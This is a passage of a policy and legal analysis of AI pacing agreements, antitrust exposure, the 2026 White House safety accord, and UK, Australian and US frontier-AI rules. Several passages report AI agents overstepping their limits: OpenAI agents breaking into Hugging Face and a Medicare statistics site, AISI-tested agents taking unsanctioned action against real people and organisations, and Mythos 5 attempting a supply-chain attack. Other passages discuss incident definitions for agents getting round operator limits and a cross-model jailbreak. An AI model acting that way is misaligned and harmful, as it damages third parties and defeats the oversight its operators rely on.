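The complaint's best sentence is that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This is close to what the Supreme Court held in *Professional Engineers*, and the companies could not easily overcome it by proving that racing is dangerous. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output or innovation.

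The companies would do better to argue that pacing improves the product, since Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and letting outsiders confirm the work. But a court could not count the benefit to people who never subscribed, even though protecting them is the main reason to slow down.

The plaintiffs' position also has a weakness, because they accept that development needs to slow for safety's sake, according to Tom's Hardware, yet claim damages for slower improvement. They can reconcile the two by arguing that each company should answer for its own products, and that a collective limit lets a careless developer escape responsibility by matching the average. This argument is serious because, if a common limit allowed three months of safety work and one company needed six, its executives could defend a release at three months by pointing to the agreement.

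But individual accountability depends on someone enforcing it, and the record of voluntary commitments since 2023 is poor. In the same month as Amodei's essay, Anthropic decided not to give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model. Amodei was asking for more outside scrutiny while his company declined an established form of it, and the British arrangements gave nobody the power to require the testing.

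### The same exchange in a different host

If the four executives had tried to hold this conversation inside the Frontier Model Forum, SpaceXAI would have been left out because it isn't a member, and Meta would have been included. The conversation might not have happened at all, since according to Chris Meserole, antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing even how to counter the copying of their models. If the members had discussed slowing down anyway and then done so, the plaintiffs could have demanded the minutes and might have sued the Forum too.

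Meeting there would not have been illegal in itself. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California dismissed a case against guitar makers who had adopted similar advertising rules. It ruled that attending trade association meetings where members exchange information and argue for strategies does not by itself suggest an agreement. But an association is a bad place to decide how fast to develop a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American car makers and their association for conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust fumes. The companies had presented the arrangement as joint research. They settled within the year without admitting anything, and promised not to restrain one another's development of the technology. Their purpose was the opposite of Amodei's, but both arrangements involved competitors deciding together how fast to innovate.

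An open standards organisation could have carried out half of his second step by writing a common test for agents that escape their enclosures. Cohere and university researchers would have voted alongside the market leaders, and a court would have judged the work under the rule of reason. If the exchange of 12 September had been a proposal to the organisation, it would have gone through a comment period with published objections and taken many months. The organisation could not have carried out the other half, a limit on how fast members improve their products, because such a limit is hard to present as a technical standard.

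After *Socony-Vacuum*, a formal request from the US government would have helped the labs only if a statute backed it. An agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would have left the subscribers with almost no case. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that she would invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support efforts to pace frontier AI development, but an invitation would not exempt them from Article 101.

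The companies could have avoided most of the antitrust risk without any host by jointly asking Congress for a law that slows them all. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects such requests from antitrust liability. Much of Amodei's essay was already such a request, but he also suggested that companies start coordinating before the law passed, which was open to antitrust challenge.

His next essay was closer to the safer form. In September, the second step had been for companies to coordinate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, restated it as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He outlined legislation with five elements, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and described steps that Anthropic was taking alone. He also described how companies could influence one another without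 an agreement. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then tend to become more interested in the practice.

That is lawful, because each company decides for itself. It may work for practices that burden a company little, such as letting evaluators in. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build faster by staying near the front to set an example. Putting off recruits is in any case a small penalty compared with the gains from a commanding lead, and Amodei's own proposal for speed limits relies on legislation to impose a larger one.

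## Government-brokered promises and binding rules, June to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, all four companies in their lawsuit, along with Meta and Nvidia, signed a safety document with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, which may explain why Mark Zuckerberg was willing to sign after rejecting Amodei's call to slow down. Over the next two months, ministers in Australia and members of parliament in Britain concluded that voluntary promises were not enough. California already had a binding law on frontier AI, and New York and Illinois had set start dates for theirs.

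### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

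1. internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially around cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other people's systems;
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
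4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The scheme resembles a listed company's financial audit, in which an outside firm reports to a committee of directors. But financial auditors work to common accounting rules, and investors can read their opinion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the four promises do not require it to show the results to the public or the government. Two companies could therefore both pass even if one had a much easier audit.

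*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no legal duties. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but that person would need powers from another source to punish a company that dismissed its auditor. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the accord could become a first draft of a statute.

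### One agreement or six promises

For antitrust purposes, the accord is partly an agreement between competitors and partly a set of parallel promises. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and six companies signed the same text, which is clearer evidence of an agreement than the exchange of posts on 12 September. But the text also makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company can set up all four layers without speaking to the other five, and they could not sue it for failing to do so.

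Even if a court treated the four layers as an agreement, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm. Hiring an auditor does not raise prices or delay a product, unless the companies also agree on what must happen after a bad audit.

The companies' further promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices carries a greater antitrust risk, because those meetings are joint conduct by competitors. If the companies write a common test for agents that escape containment, and each decides for itself how to respond to the result, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little wrong. But if they agree that nobody will release a model that fails, they are restricting output, and the President's signature would not protect them. As in *Socony-Vacuum*, they would need a statute and would have to follow its procedure. Six invited companies would also struggle to qualify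 as a standards organisation under the 2004 amendment, which requires a balance of interests.

Officials at the meetings may keep the conversation away from prices and launch dates, but they can't stop a private lawsuit. The companies also can't count on the FTC's approval, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of their requests for antitrust exemptions, according to Fladgate. The subscribers suing in California could ask for records of the meetings, since all four defendants promised to take part. The companies could reduce their legal risk by signing a written contract to develop tests together and notifying the government under the 1984 Act.

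### The first two months

When officials met the signatories again on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Presumably some of them had not yet hired any, although the third layer adds the most to what companies already did for themselves.

OpenAI had much of the rest in place by then. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes how the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses and cuts off internet access for the computers that train them. An internal advisory group may review OpenAI's safety decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These measures resemble the first and fourth layers. But OpenAI links the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in in July, so it might have introduced them without the accord.

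On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents, and these could help the auditors. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that they define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that get round their operator's limits. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, it does not count as uninstructed. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of becoming one.

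Common definitions are useful because a company that writes its own can report fewer incidents by defining them narrowly. The agencies also recommend outside auditors, tested shutdown procedures, and starting or resuming a training run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They ask companies to report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI testers and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. All ten practices are voluntary, and NIST presents them as a step toward carrying out a recommendation in a 2025 White House plan, not as part of the accord.

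### UK AISI's offer

Four days before the American agencies published their list, UK AISI offered to develop technical practices with developers. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI had outpaced several of the methods for managing its risks, and dangers were appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The institute therefore considers practices and controls for training and evaluation the most urgent, as Daws also reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026). This change of emphasis is sensible, because an inspection shortly before release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during a test.

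Independent testers evidently need containment practices as much as the labs do. During a routine cyber evaluation, agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that others rely on.

UK AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", but it hopes that agreed best practice could later inform formal technical standards. Britain recently took a similar route with the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary text intended as the basis for a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI published a technical specification based on it about three months later. Regulators can refer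 to such a specification in rules, and customers can demand it in contracts. In October 2026 Britain and Canada also agreed to develop compatible AI security standards, so that each could recognise the other's, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

A standard on containing models would be hard to write without seeing how the newest ones behave. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies on the companies' goodwill for access. In September that goodwill may not have been enough. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior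 American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, although UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier.

### Plans for binding rules in Australia and Britain

Australia's government acted after an accident of its own. In June an OpenAI agent got into a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australians learned of it in September, and the government later called the company's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to:

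- keep up security controls from development to deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The announcement included no draft law or start date. The government has not defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly", and how demanding the duties are will depend on these definitions.

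In Britain the pressure came from parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop a dangerous one. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each developer applies its own threshold and judges whether it has met it.

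The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, UK AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. The regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Keeping UK AISI separate from the regulator makes sense, because companies may be less open with researchers who can also suspend their services.

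None of this binds the government. A second committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already asked for AI legislation in September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The government has two months to answer such reports, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in January 2027.

### The American state laws and the federal draft

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve colleagues, describes the approach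 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. One of those colleagues has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Zhu's study of silent revisions shows why that rule is useful. The state can penalize a company up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish the required documents, making false or misleading statements, failing to report a critical incident or breaking its own framework. But the company decides what to promise in its framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep it vague. The maximum penalty is also only about 17 hours of revenue for the smallest company with these duties, so bad publicity will be the stronger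 deterrent for most frontier developers.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. Those audits will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

The Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June, would close that gap. According to Transformer, a frontier developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation, an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate and whether the company follows them. If the precautions are inadequate, the auditor would say what to change.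 CAISI would get $100 million a year, about ten times what Congress gives it now.

In return, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use them. The blocked laws would probably include those on frontier safety. House Democrats opposed the draft, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Tam lists audits, incident reports, tests before release and shutdown mechanisms among the proposals in several bipartisan bills, but Congress had passed none of the bills by late November.

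| Text | Legal force in early December 2026 | Start | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Signed 29 September 2026 | Auditors whom the companies choose |
| UK AISI's best practice | None | Announced 12 October 2026 | Nobody |
| American incident practices | None | Published 16 October 2026 | Nobody |
| Australian plan | None until parliament legislates | No date | A new regulator |
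| *Guardrails for growth* | None, as it only makes recommendations | No date, with a bill sought for the next session | A new regulator |
| Great American AI Act | None, as a discussion draft | No date | Auditors licensed by CAISI |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | January 2026 | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | January 2027 | State officials |
| Illinois' audit law | Binding | Audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |

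### How a law can use a standard that somebody else wrote

If a legislature writes a test for biological weapons knowledge into a statute, the test will be out of date within months. The legislature can instead impose a general duty and let an expert body write and update the test. SB 53 does this loosely, by requiring large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. This could give some legal weight to technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, which are not binding on their own.

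The EU Code of Practice sets a higher standard, requiring signatories to have a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice (METR, 2025). Their duty therefore grows as the industry improves. But it could stop growing if the leading companies agreed to improve no further, as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning. This risk gives competition authorities another reason to watch what the labs agree on.

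The Great American AI Act would divide the work more formally. Suppose Congress has passed the draft and a developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology. The auditor checks the model with a test from a private standards body. The model passes, but a customer later uses it to make a toxin that injures people. General American law would decide who is liable, unless the final bill provides otherwise.

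| Step | Who acts | Who is liable if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Congress requires the developer to retain a licensed auditor | The developer, if it has none |
| Licence | CAISI approves the auditor | Usually nobody, because people can't normally sue the federal government over discretionary decisions |
| Test | The standards body writes it | The standards body, under antitrust law if a member rigged the test, and occasionally for negligence |
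| Audit | The auditor applies the test and reports | The auditor, to the developer under their contract, and possibly to the injured people |
| Release | The developer decides | The developer, if it was negligent or its product was defective |

Most American courts have been reluctant to hold standards bodies liable for injuries caused by other people's products. One exception came in 1996, when New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, a trade body, in the case of a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association had resisted an early screening test for blood donors. It neither collected the blood nor gave the transfusion, but the court found that blood banks relied on its standards and that it owed patients a duty of care. A body that writes safety tests for AI would face the same argument, and might respond by writing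 stricter tests or declining to write any.

The developer can still be liable even if everyone else in the chain did their work properly. Courts generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. This helps safety, since a company that knows its model is dangerous can't rely on a certificate to escape liability.

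Under the June draft, a developer could ignore the auditor's advice. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the bill she planned to introduce would require developers to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. That would make the audit much more effective, but it would also let a private firm stop a product, which raises the constitutional objection that brokers have raised against FINRA. CAISI would probably have to review the auditor's order before it took effect. The planned self-regulator, SAFA, also intends to certify auditors, but no statute would require companies to hire or obey them.

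### What the rules leave for the labs to agree on

If a law made every developer take the same precautions, the labs would have less need to promise them to one another. This argument is strongest for a pause, because a law would bind reluctant companies without creating an antitrust risk. The regulator that the Commons committee wants would have the power to impose a pause, but only in Britain, and most of the leading labs could move a paused training run to another country.

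Binding rules are much less useful against a live threat. Suppose a lab discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. If nobody has been harmed, the lab may not have to report it. If it does, California's law allows 15 days in most cases and New York's allows 72 hours, and both reports go to state officials, not to the other labs. Those labs need to know within hours and in private, because publishing the flaw would also warn attackers. The Forum's 2025 agreement exists so that labs can share such warnings.

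Mandatory reporting can discourage private warnings, as the Forum argued in its May paper. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use information that a company volunteers. The government's announcement did not mention them, but according to Piper Alderman, the government had separately accepted a recommendation to explore something similar. A law with such a protection would support information exchange between labs rather than discourage it.

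Rules are also slow to take effect. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, and Australia has yet to publish a bill. The labs' agents are already breaking into other people's systems, and until such laws are in force, the labs' agreements and separate promises will have to serve in their place.

Developers abroad are a problem for both laws and the labs' agreements. UK AISI found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A regulator can fine a company that operates in its country but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, signed the White House accord or is helping to organise SAFA.

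On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members of parliament that he wanted the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. UK AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

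The compact would come at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with the position of Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Even if Trump changes his mind, each government would need its own law to bind its developers, because G20 declarations are political commitments.
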